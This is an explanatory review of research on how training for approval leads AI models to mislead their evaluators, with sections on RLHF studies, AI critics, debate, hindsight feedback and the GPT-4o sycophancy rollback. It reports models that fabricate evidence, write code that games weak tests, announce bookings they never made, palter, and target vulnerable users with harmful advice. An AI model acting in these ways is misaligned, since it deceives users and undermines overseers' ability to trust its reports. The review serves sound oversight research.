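Even well-judged suspicion isn't always enough. Lang and colleagues describe a small problem in which no fixed way of rating logs makes a thorough job the agent's best option. An agent might choose between a thorough job that occasionally fails in plain view, a sham that always produces the log of a success, and a deliberate failure. If raters score the success log above the failure log, the sham is the surest way to get the higher score. If they score it below, the agent does best by failing on purpose.

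The model leaves out some other ways to mislead a rater. What the rater sees depends only on the state of the computer, so the agent can't write to them directly. Lang and colleagues mention an AI that manages someone's savings and falsely assures them that their balance is growing. The model also assumes the rater has all the time and skill needed to judge what they see, which the people in the next section's experiments didn't have.

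Some agents built on language models already behave much like the installer when they report on their work. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 language models tasks that obstacles in the environment kept them from completing as asked. The models typically concealed the failure, for example by guessing a result or making up a file that should have existed. Changes to the prompt reduced this only a little. The tests can't show whether training on partial views caused the behaviour, since a model could also have learned it from human writing.

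## Evaluators with three to ten minutes to judge

The rater in Lang and colleagues' model had enough time and skill but an incomplete log. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied evaluators who had the full text or program but only three minutes to check an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to check a program. They rated a language model's work from before and after RLHF, and the researchers compared the ratings with the correct answers. This was the first direct measurement with human raters of how RLHF changes the gap between how correct a model's work looks and how correct it is.

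### Three kinds of reward

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The true reward $R^*$ is 1 if an output is correct and 0 if it isn't. The human reward $R^{\text{human}}$ is 1 if an evaluator with limited time judges it correct. Asking people about every output would cost too much, so training uses an automatic substitute, $R^{\text{train}}$. RLHF raises $R^{\text{train}}$ directly. If evaluators share the substitute's weaknesses, it also raises $R^{\text{human}}$ without raising $R^*$.

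The passages came from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about texts of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments). A model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The programs were Python solutions to difficult coding problems from APPS. Both models had 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024.

The researchers trained the question-answering model twice, using a different reward model each time. The "task-specific" reward model had learned to imitate people's verdicts on answers and arguments from the same set of questions. The "general" one had learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' replies. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators had mostly tried a program on two or three simple inputs, so the researchers set the training reward to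 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This crude rule had a correlation of 0.59 with human ratings, almost as high as the 0.63 between two humans. The correlation between true correctness and human ratings was only 0.49.

The 35 people who judged answers were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and the 10 who judged programs were students with Python experience. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of a model they were rating. The program evaluators could run the code on their own inputs.

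### Approval without better answers

| Measure | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) puts the fall under the general reward at 1.8 points, based on the published chart. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators judged to be right. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on items that both versions of the model got wrong. After training with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin.

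The table also gives a rough idea of where the extra approval came from. Let $f$ be the share of all outputs that are wrong but approved. If correctness stays the same, every extra wrong approval adds one to both approval and wrong verdicts, while every extra right approval adds one to approval and removes one wrong verdict. So

$$\Delta f = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta\,\text{approval} + \Delta\,\text{wrong verdicts}\right).$$

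This gives increases of about 11, 8 and 14 points. Wrong outputs account for the whole increase in approval for programs and nearly all of it for the general reward. With the task-specific reward, approval of wrong answers rose about 5 points more than total approval, so approval of right answers must have fallen by about that much.

Depending on the run, between 71 and 90 per cent of evaluators made more mistakes after the model was trained, so a few gullible raters can't explain the results. The evaluators also tried at least as hard. Those judging answers used the full three minutes for both versions of the model, and those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests.

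### How the models won approval

Both versions of the question-answering model made up evidence, but the trained version did it more convincingly. When asked what would happen if funds were redirected to open-access journals, it supported its answer with invented economic statistics, and an evaluator gave those statistics as a reason for agreeing. The untrained model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which evaluators noticed. The trained model defended the same answer throughout, and its reasoning errors were harder to spot.

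The trained programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and a more tangled structure. Evaluators who couldn't follow it relied on their own tests, which were usually simple. On one problem, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's. The untrained model's program passed 58.3 per cent of the benchmark's tests, but its layout was clear enough for evaluators to find the mistake. Nobody had asked for code that was hard to read, but the training reward only checked two easy inputs, so a program could get the full reward even if it failed on every other input.

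To test whether the flawed reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues trained further models directly on true correctness. Evaluators rated 160 of the original 250 items for each task. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than before, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, evaluators often chose "unsure" because the training had rewarded only correct answers, not the arguments for them.

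They also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It scored an AUROC of 0.993 on a "sleeper agent", a model with a planted backdoor that made it write flawed code, but did no better than chance on the model trained with RLHF. A backdoor switches a model between two ways of working, which may leave a clear trace in its activity. The RLHF model may have had no internal signal that its programs were wrong.

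### Untimed judgment as a stand-in for endorsement

Wen and colleagues say that expert evaluators without a time limit, often several together, usually establish the true reward. For QuALITY, three to five such readers settled each answer. For APPS, people without a time limit wrote the tests, 34 per problem on average. These verdicts are a reasonable stand-in for endorsement. The readers had enough time and the whole passage, and they hadn't read the model's argument, so it couldn't have misled them.

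The stand-in has some weaknesses. Endorsement has to come from the same person, but these verdicts came from other people. This hardly matters when a passage clearly supports one answer, but it would matter for a poem or a policy. The measure also covers only correctness, so an unreadable program that passes every test gets full marks, even though an engineer with an afternoon to review it might reject it. Tests can also miss errors. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) explains that the programming benchmark CodeContests+ added test cases to an older set partly because too many wrong programs were passing.

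Extra time doesn't always help. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), freelancers answered 48 questions each on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question, which was right 75 per cent of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They got 74 per cent right, no better than if they had accepted every answer. They also became more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), experienced contract programmers took a median of 50 minutes to review a piece of code and still missed many bugs, partly because they didn't know the relevant software libraries.

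Untimed judgment measures endorsement well only when the judges can find the answer in the time they take. QuALITY meets this condition because the answer is in the passage.

### A reward model that never saw the passage

The reward model in the question-answering experiment had no access to the passage. Wen and colleagues' table of training inputs lists only the question, the answer options, the chosen answer and the argument. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll confirmed this from the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique accepted at ICLR 2026. They also found that the model being trained received only the beginning of each passage, because the code cut its input to 482 tokens. They asked GPT-4o to compare the cut passages with the originals, and in about 88 per cent of cases it judged that too little remained to determine the answer.

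Under these conditions the model could hardly learn to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't have identified a correct answer, so a persuasive argument was the only reliable way to earn reward. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as in the paper. They then gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and asked for reasoning before the answer. With these changes, accuracy rose along with reward, reaching over 70 per cent.

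They conclude that the missing text entirely explains the reward hacking, but another of their runs casts doubt on this. When they cut the stories again and kept their other changes, accuracy dropped to about the level of guessing, but the combination of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The newer model or the new prompts must also have made a difference. They didn't repeat the human ratings, the task-specific run or the programming experiment, though they found that the last had milder truncation, affecting about a third of the problem descriptions, and a short output limit that might have encouraged dense code.

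Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, since a hurried judge can't read a long article either. That is true of many real raters. But their evaluators did have the passage, if only for three minutes, and the paper presents the training as standard practice. The question-answering results are better evidence of what happens when a reward can't depend on the truth than of what RLHF usually does. The criticism affects the programming results less, although the reward there was a two-test rule instead of human ratings.

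Later experiments found similar effects in other settings, including one with an AI judge, whose weaknesses differ from those of a hurried person. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect evaluator rating to more than 80 per cent. On a benchmark about selling products, it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and misleading half-truths. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics, with a weaker AI as its judge. The judge could read the whole problem, so missing text does not explain why the reward kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall. Before training was a third complete, about 90 per cent of the solutions contained remarks that imitated the judge or another participant.

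### Help from AI critics

If evaluators approve bad work because they miss its errors, an AI could point the errors out. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model, CriticGPT, to do this. It reads a question and an answer, quotes parts of the answer, and comments on what is wrong with each.

Contractors inserted subtle bugs into working code and recorded what they had changed. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the critic was trained on these ratings by RLHF. Unlike most raters, the contractors already knew of at least one serious bug, so a smooth critique that missed it was less likely to persuade them.

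CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did. On code with natural errors, contractors preferred its critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time. Earlier raters had marked some ChatGPT training data as "flawless", and CriticGPT found hundreds of errors in it. But it sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer that didn't exist.

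Newer systems show the same trade-off between finding faults and inventing them. In *PRISM* (2026), which tested AI reviewers of scientific papers, the most thorough system found 64 per cent of the critical flaws, while human reviews found 31 per cent. At least 3.6 per cent of the flaws it reported were invented, as were at least 16.2 per cent of those reported by another system. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that AI reviewers often reject correct programs, and that more elaborate instructions can make this worse. An evaluator who trusted such a reviewer would disapprove of work they would endorse.

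A conventional program can sometimes help an AI reviewer catch errors it would otherwise miss. In *Beyond Blind Spots*, Fandina, Farchi and colleagues (2025) tested four AI judges on 100 programs in COBOL, an old business programming language. Alone, the judges detected about 45 to 63 per cent of the errors. With hints from a checker that analysed the code, the best judge detected 74 per cent.

Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a weaker judge. In five pairings of AI models, the stronger model solved problems and criticised the solutions, and the weaker one decided whether each solution was correct. They compared this with having the stronger model defend its solution without a critic. The critic lowered the false positive rate by 7.3 to 10.0 points in three pairings and had no effect in the other two.

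In the three successful pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right from wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge checked much less for itself once it had a critique. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible, because a judge who repeats a critic's opinion can't be more accurate than the critic. Letting the two sides reply to each other added no measurable benefit, so most of the help came from one critique.

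### Debate between two AIs

A critic may be wrong, and the evaluator may be unable to tell. In a debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute, so a judge who couldn't find an error alone will recognise it when the opposing AI explains it.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test, with 507 human participants and several AI judges. The topics were scientific and technical developments that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic, so accuracy before any help was close to or below 50 per cent. The study mainly compared debate with a single adviser, who argued for the right answer in half the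 cases and the wrong one in the rest.

| Judge | Help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual people | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Individual people | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

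Debate helped people, but individuals still got 42 per cent of the questions wrong afterwards. Voting worked better than discussion, which left accuracy almost unchanged. People were also more accurate when they were confident. They made 28 per cent of their judgments with at least 85 per cent confidence, and three quarters of those were right. Debate helped some AI judges and hurt others. The fall in accuracy for Claude Sonnet 4 could be chance, but Gemma, a small open model, lost almost 25 points and ended up slightly worse than a coin toss. If a developer replaced human judges with a cheap model, debate could therefore lower accuracy instead of raising it.

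The gains also depend on what people believe beforehand. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested judgments about COVID-19 and found the largest benefit, a 15.2 per cent improvement over a single adviser, among people who already held mainstream views.

Evaluators are harder to help when they know that an AI is usually right. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people questioned a chatbot about problems on which it was right three times in four. Half of them first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers. Their accuracy was 73 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. The chatbot alone would have scored 75 per cent. The arguments did make people more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. These cases matter most for oversight, because approval and endorsement already agree in most of the others.

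Some help made no difference or did harm. The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers for 20 minutes were split into two groups, one of which also received a list of things to check, written by GPT-4. The group with the list scored 73 per cent and the group without it scored 74. In the first wave of participants, the list made people significantly less accurate.

### Training against a critic

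These studies of human judges tested help with existing models, whereas Wen and colleagues' evaluators judged a model trained for approval. Such a model might also learn to get past the critic. Kenton and colleagues tested this with an AI judge. One model both wrote solutions and criticised them, and training improved it at both. When a solution received a reward of $r$ from the judge, the critic received $1 - r$, so each role gained only at the other's expense.

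Without a critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 per cent and then declined. With a critic, it peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed there for much longer. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 per cent, so the critic recovered about 45 per cent of the difference. The steadiness is probably worth more than the two extra points, because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

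The critic also had an incentive to mislead, because its reward depended on convincing the judge. In early tests it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think this will normally happen unless developers restrict the critic. They limited it to between 50 and 150 words, which kept the contest balanced but left less room to explain a subtle error. Instructions to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, and by the end of training the critic rarely conceded that a solution was correct. When the researchers weakened the judge by not letting it reason before answering, the critic invented quotations from the solution and claimed that the solution was based on a misreading of the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solution's author reply made the weak judge more reliable, although the author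 also resorted to capital letters and accusations.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu objected to relying on AI assistants in the SmartVault because even a critic that never bluffed might be unable to explain everything the other model had learned.

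## A shopping assistant rated before and after the purchase

A critic can only point out errors that are already in an answer when the evaluator reads it. Advice is harder to judge, because much of its value depends on what the person does with it later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a chatbot that helps people choose products in an online shop. They compared buyers' ratings of the chatbot at the end of the conversation with the ratings the same buyers gave once they knew what they had bought. The second rating is *hindsight feedback*, which a rater gives after seeing the real or simulated results of the AI's advice. It comes from the same person as the first rating, as endorsement must, whereas the verdicts in Wen and colleagues' study came from experts.

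In one example, a shop had three televisions at $1,021, $1,486 and $1,816. All three had 4K resolution, but the buyer needed 8K and could see only the prices. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that the two cheaper sets had 8K, and the buyer chose the one for $1,021. A chatbot trained on hindsight feedback said that none of the three did, and the buyer bought nothing.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

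Let $z$ be the buyer's state of mind after the conversation, $a(z)$ what they then decide to buy, $s$ the real features of the products, and $U$ how well the purchase serves the buyer. At the end of the conversation, the buyer can only predict $U$ from what they believe. In simplified form, this prediction is the *foresight value*:

$$V_{\text{fore}} = \sum_s b(s \mid z)\, U(s, a(z)).$$

Here $b(s \mid z)$ is the probability the buyer gives to each possible set of features. The *hindsight value* replaces the buyer's belief with the probabilities $P_W(s)$ from a *world model*, a separate model that predicts outcomes without seeing what the chatbot said:

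$$V_{\text{hind}} = \sum_s P_W(s)\, U(s, a(z)).$$

The chatbot can raise the foresight value by improving the buyer's decision or by making the buyer more optimistic, but it can raise the hindsight value only by improving the decision.

Liang and colleagues set $U$ to 0 if the buyer buys nothing, −1 if the product lacks the required feature, and 1 if it has the feature. If the buyer also wants a low price, $U$ for a suitable product is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, if the buyer pays $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest one costs $1,438, $U$ is 0.77.

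Suppose price doesn't matter, the buyer is 90 per cent sure of the false claim that the set has 8K, and the world model assigns that claim a 30 per cent probability.

| What the chatbot tells the buyer | Decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value, world model unsure | Real utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The $1,021 set has 8K | Buy it | 0.8 | −0.4 | −1 |
| No set has 8K | Buy nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

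Immediate feedback rewards the lie. Hindsight feedback rewards the truth, even though the world model is far from certain.

### Results with simulated buyers

Two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, played the chatbot, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B played the buyer. The simulated buyer consulted the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy from each, and chose the shop with the better service. The researchers trained each chatbot on 10,000 such comparisons and tested it on 1,200 new scenarios.

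With immediate feedback, the buyer chose before learning anything about the outcome of the purchase. With *partial hindsight*, the buyer first learned part of the outcome, such as whether the product met the requirement, and with *oracle hindsight*, all of it. The first version of *RLHS* (2025) gives results for all three on Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1. PPO keeps generating new answers during training and scores them with a reward model, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses a fixed set of comparisons.

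| Feedback in training | Satisfaction (PPO) | True utility (PPO) | Satisfaction (DPO) | True utility (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Oracle hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. Buyers would have been better off buying nothing, which scores 0. The lowest score a purchase can get is −1, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71 per cent of buyers ended up with a product that lacked what they needed. A developer who compared these chatbots by satisfaction would pick the one with the lowest utility.

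The gap between satisfaction and utility was larger with PPO than with DPO, probably because PPO can keep finding new answers that the reward model overrates. Partial hindsight provided most of the benefit, and learning everything about the other products added only about 0.05 points of utility.

*Machine Bullshit*, by members of the same group, examined how RLHF on immediate ratings had changed the shopping chatbots' claims. When a product lacked the required feature, Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had it in 11.8 per cent of cases before RLHF and 67.9 per cent after. When the chatbot had no information about the feature, the share rose from 20.9 to 84.5 per cent. The researchers also asked the model multiple-choice questions to estimate what it took to be true. They concluded that it had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about it. This is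 some evidence that the SmartVault situation, in which the AI has information that its output doesn't convey, can occur in practice.

The most harmful tactic after training was paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. For example, a chatbot might praise a fund's past returns and leave out its risks. A fact-checker looking only for false sentences would miss this. The loss of utility associated with paltering rose from 0.49 to 0.89 points, while the loss from unverified claims hardly changed.

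### Results with people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and gave half of them a version of Llama-3-8B trained on immediate feedback and the other half a version trained on partial hindsight. Each participant received a shopping requirement, chose questions from a short menu, read prepared answers from the chatbot, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used returns to measure regret.

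| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating | Hindsight rating | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Partial hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two chatbots received almost identical immediate ratings, even though one was much worse. After buyers learned the facts, the worse chatbot's rating dropped by more than a point, while the other's stayed the same. Immediate ratings correlated with true utility only for the chatbot trained on hindsight. That chatbot's hallucination rate was zero across the study's ten scenarios, compared with 80 per cent for the other.

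The simulated buyers had been far more satisfied with the chatbots trained on immediate feedback, but people liked the two kinds of chatbot about equally. The comparison isn't exact, because the satisfaction scores above are for Llama-2-7B. In a separate check, the AI buyer's preference between two shops matched that of the majority of human raters every time, and its purchases matched the majority's 95 per cent of the time. A majority vote hides disagreement among raters, so the check doesn't show how well the AI buyer predicts individual people.

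The study is good evidence that training a chatbot on hindsight feedback from an AI can make it serve people better. It is weaker evidence about how a chatbot trained on people's own ratings would behave, because AI buyers supplied all the training feedback. Participants also spent no money of their own, and they learned the outcome immediately instead of by using the product over time.

### Truthfulness outside the shop

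Training also affected the models' accuracy on two tests that are unrelated to shopping and don't rely on a rater's satisfaction. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit false answers, training on immediate feedback made both models less accurate, and training on partial hindsight made them more accurate. On HaluEval, which asks whether a text contains invented content, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on summaries went from 58 per cent to 51 with immediate feedback and to 60 with hindsight. Its accuracy on question answering went from 57 per cent to 50 with immediate feedback and to 58 with hindsight. The HaluEval scores suggest that hindsight mostly prevented damage, since its gains over the untrained model were small.

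The July 2026 version of *RLHS* adds restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses, where hindsight again produced better results. In all three settings, each option has eight features that are present, absent or unspecified, so it is unusually easy to check whether advice was good. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) applies a similar idea to safety, using simulated long-term consequences to refine the reward. On average, its method won more than 70 per cent of comparisons with the strongest alternative.

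### How good the predicted outcomes must be

Liang and colleagues argue that a world model can be inaccurate and still useful, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot says. The chatbot therefore has no incentive to manipulate them. But it can exploit an error without causing it. In the television example, lying scores higher than telling the truth when the world model gives the set more than a 50 per cent chance of having 8K. If the world model gave one brand's 4K sets a 60 per cent chance of having 8K, falsely claiming that they did would score 0.2, compared with 0 for the truth. Training would then favour lying about that brand. This is the same problem as the engineer's leap-year blind spot, except that the error is in the world model.

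To test a weaker world model, Liang and colleagues replaced Llama-3.1-70B with the chatbot's own model, which is about a tenth of the size. With PPO, true utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12 but remained well above the −0.71 from immediate feedback. This result is encouraging but hard to interpret. The later version of the paper attributes the 0.18 to outcomes simulated by Llama-3.1-70B, while the first version reports the same figure but describes the outcomes as ground truth supplied by the system. It is therefore unclear how much the world model had to predict without being given the correct outcomes. This matters for uses such as medical or career advice, where nobody can supply the correct outcomes.

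### Harm that the user never discovers

According to the theory behind the method, waiting longer brings the rating closer to the person's full verdict. If each step into the future counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, then after $N$ steps of hindsight, the consequences still to come can change a comparison by at most a fraction $\gamma^{N+1}$ of the largest possible difference. With $\gamma = 0.9$, that limit is 31 per cent after ten steps and 0.5 per cent after fifty.

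This guarantee assumes that people can accurately judge how well things have gone so far. The plumber's client can't do that while the old pipe is hidden, however long they wait.

Liang and colleagues report a failure of this kind in their own system. A buyer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. A $950 model and a $770 model both had them, but a chatbot trained on partial hindsight presented the $950 model as the only suitable one. The buyer bought it and would have found that the racks did adjust. The purchase scored only 0.81, but the buyer didn't know about the $770 model and so had no reason to complain. Oracle hindsight would reveal the cheaper model, but real customers rarely receive full information about the products they didn't buy. A chatbot could also wrongly persuade someone that no product was suitable. In the human study, participants who bought nothing learned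 nothing more, so their second rating couldn't have caught this.

Someone who follows advice and then has a good month can't tell whether the month would have been just as good without it. A developer therefore can't learn whether the advice helped by asking each user for a later rating, but can learn it from a comparison group. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. After a 20-minute discussion with GPT-4o, 75 per cent of participants said they had followed its advice, but the advice did not improve their well-being.

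There may also be no moment when the user discovers the truth. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) followed people who talked to an AI over a month. An AI that sought a relationship with its users lifted their mood by 2.5 percentage points more than one that avoided it. The lift shrank with repeated sessions and brought no lasting benefit to psychosocial health. Unlike a buyer who finds out that a television is 4K, these users had nothing comparable to discover. Regret is similarly hard to trace in ordinary chatbot use, where *Who's in Charge?* (2026) counts it only if the user explicitly connects it to the AI.

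### Mistakes in hindsight

Even a person who learns the outcome may draw the wrong conclusion from it. *Lessons from Luck* (2026), a paper on AI agents that learn from experience, cites Baron and Hershey's 1988 work on outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew. If a chatbot recommends a reliable washing machine and one buyer in fifty gets a faulty one, that buyer may rate the advice poorly even though it was good. With enough buyers, this bad luck averages out. But if a cheaper machine has a one in 10,000 chance of starting a fire, thousands of satisfied buyers may rate it before anyone has a reason to object.

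People also justify choices after the fact. In experiments on choice blindness, researchers secretly swap the option a person picked for another, and many people don't notice and explain why they chose the option they had actually rejected. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) connects this research to the feedback used to train AI. A buyer who has spent $1,021 may decide that they never needed 8K, and so rate the chatbot well after the purchase as well as before it. Liang and colleagues' formulas rule this out because they hold the buyer's preferences fixed.

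Asking users for a second rating can change that rating. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) used repeated surveys to follow people's views of a language model's answers. One participant found that the surveys made them notice how often the model simply affirmed them, so they became more critical of its support. This probably moved their judgment closer to endorsement, but a user who wasn't surveyed might never have reconsidered.

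*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a harder case. Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries satisfies her more than encouraging good habits, so it gradually makes her comfortable with fast food. Alice ends up truly satisfied and endorses what the assistant did, although she would have been horrified at the start. Hindsight feedback would reward the assistant, because Alice gives that feedback after the assistant has changed her attitude to fast food.

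In another example, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates his first exposure to conspiracy content at −100, but once he believes it, he rates each further exposure at 100. Over three exposures his ratings sum to 100, compared with 0 if the AI leaves him alone, so an AI that maximises this sum will convert him.

Relying on the earlier judgment instead would stop the AI from gaining by changing Bob's preferences, but it can preserve preferences that were bad to begin with. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that optimises for a patient's initial preferences and so reinforces unhealthy patterns of thought that the patient would later have questioned. They compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, and each either permits influence that people may not want or makes the AI so cautious that it often does nothing.

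Developers could also stop training an AI to pursue later outcomes. In *MONA* (2025), an overseer rewards each step according to how useful they expect it to be, and the AI doesn't optimise for rewards from later steps. It then has no reason to learn an opaque plan that is rewarded only at the end. But the reward again depends on the overseer's foresight, and an overseer who believed the shopping chatbot's claim about 8K would reward the lie. This approach therefore needs overseers who know more than the buyer does.

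## Chatbot users' ratings in ChatGPT and Claude

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. One change in the update was an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, compared with 200 people in the shopping study.

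### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT‑4o to users on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see a problem. The model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please people at the expense of their interests. It praised them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

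OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to these signals and also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

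An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. A user shows ChatGPT a weak business plan. Honest criticism would score 0.8 on the other signals and 0.6 on thumbs, while praise would score 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs make up a share $w$ of the total reward, the two answers earn

$$\text{criticism: } 0.8 - 0.2w, \qquad \text{praise: } 0.6 + 0.3w.$$

Training favours praise over criticism once $w$ is above 0.4. Suppose $w$ starts at 0.15 and each of two changes raises it by 0.15. Either change alone brings $w$ to 0.3, so training still favours criticism, but both together bring it to 0.45, so training favours praise.

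OpenAI's usual tests of the model's abilities and behaviour looked good, but none of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Such a test counts thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. This is much the same immediate approval that training had just rewarded, so the test was unlikely to reveal a fault that users approved of.

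Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought that the model felt slightly off. They didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI launched the model because of the users' ratings, despite the testers' impressions. It later called this "the wrong call".

The episode is good evidence that approval can mislead a developer, but weaker evidence about what caused the flattery. OpenAI wrote only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, and neither account includes an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. The accounts also don't cover what users in the trial thought of the model a month later, and some may still have liked it.

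OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some volunteers try new models early. In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Relying on long-term satisfaction resembles hindsight training and has the same weakness, because some users never discover what went wrong.

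The company did not abandon thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said that a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, which seems right, because a user who presses it has normally noticed a fault. But a user may give a thumbs-up to a response whose faults they missed.

### Manipulation aimed at a small minority

Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reported tests of a reward of this kind on simulated users. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the conversations with the best and worst ratings. In one task, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to announce bookings that it hadn't made. In another task,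 users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as drug use and rewarded it for encouraging them to give in. The model had already been through safety training and behaved well almost all the time at first, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging harmful behaviour. The researchers therefore made only 2 per cent of the simulated users susceptible, and described those users to the model as gullible or over-dependent. The model learned to do this with these users and kept giving appropriate advice to everyone else. It also learned to target susceptible users whose descriptions didn't call them gullible.

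We can see why so small a share is enough by writing the average reward as

$$R = 0.98\,R_{\text{most}} + 0.02\,R_{\text{few}}.$$

If the model can tell the two groups apart, it can raise $R_{\text{few}}$ without lowering $R_{\text{most}}$. A smaller minority weakens the incentive to do this but doesn't reverse it, and also makes the behaviour harder to find. An auditor who reads 100 random conversations has a 13 per cent chance of finding no susceptible users.

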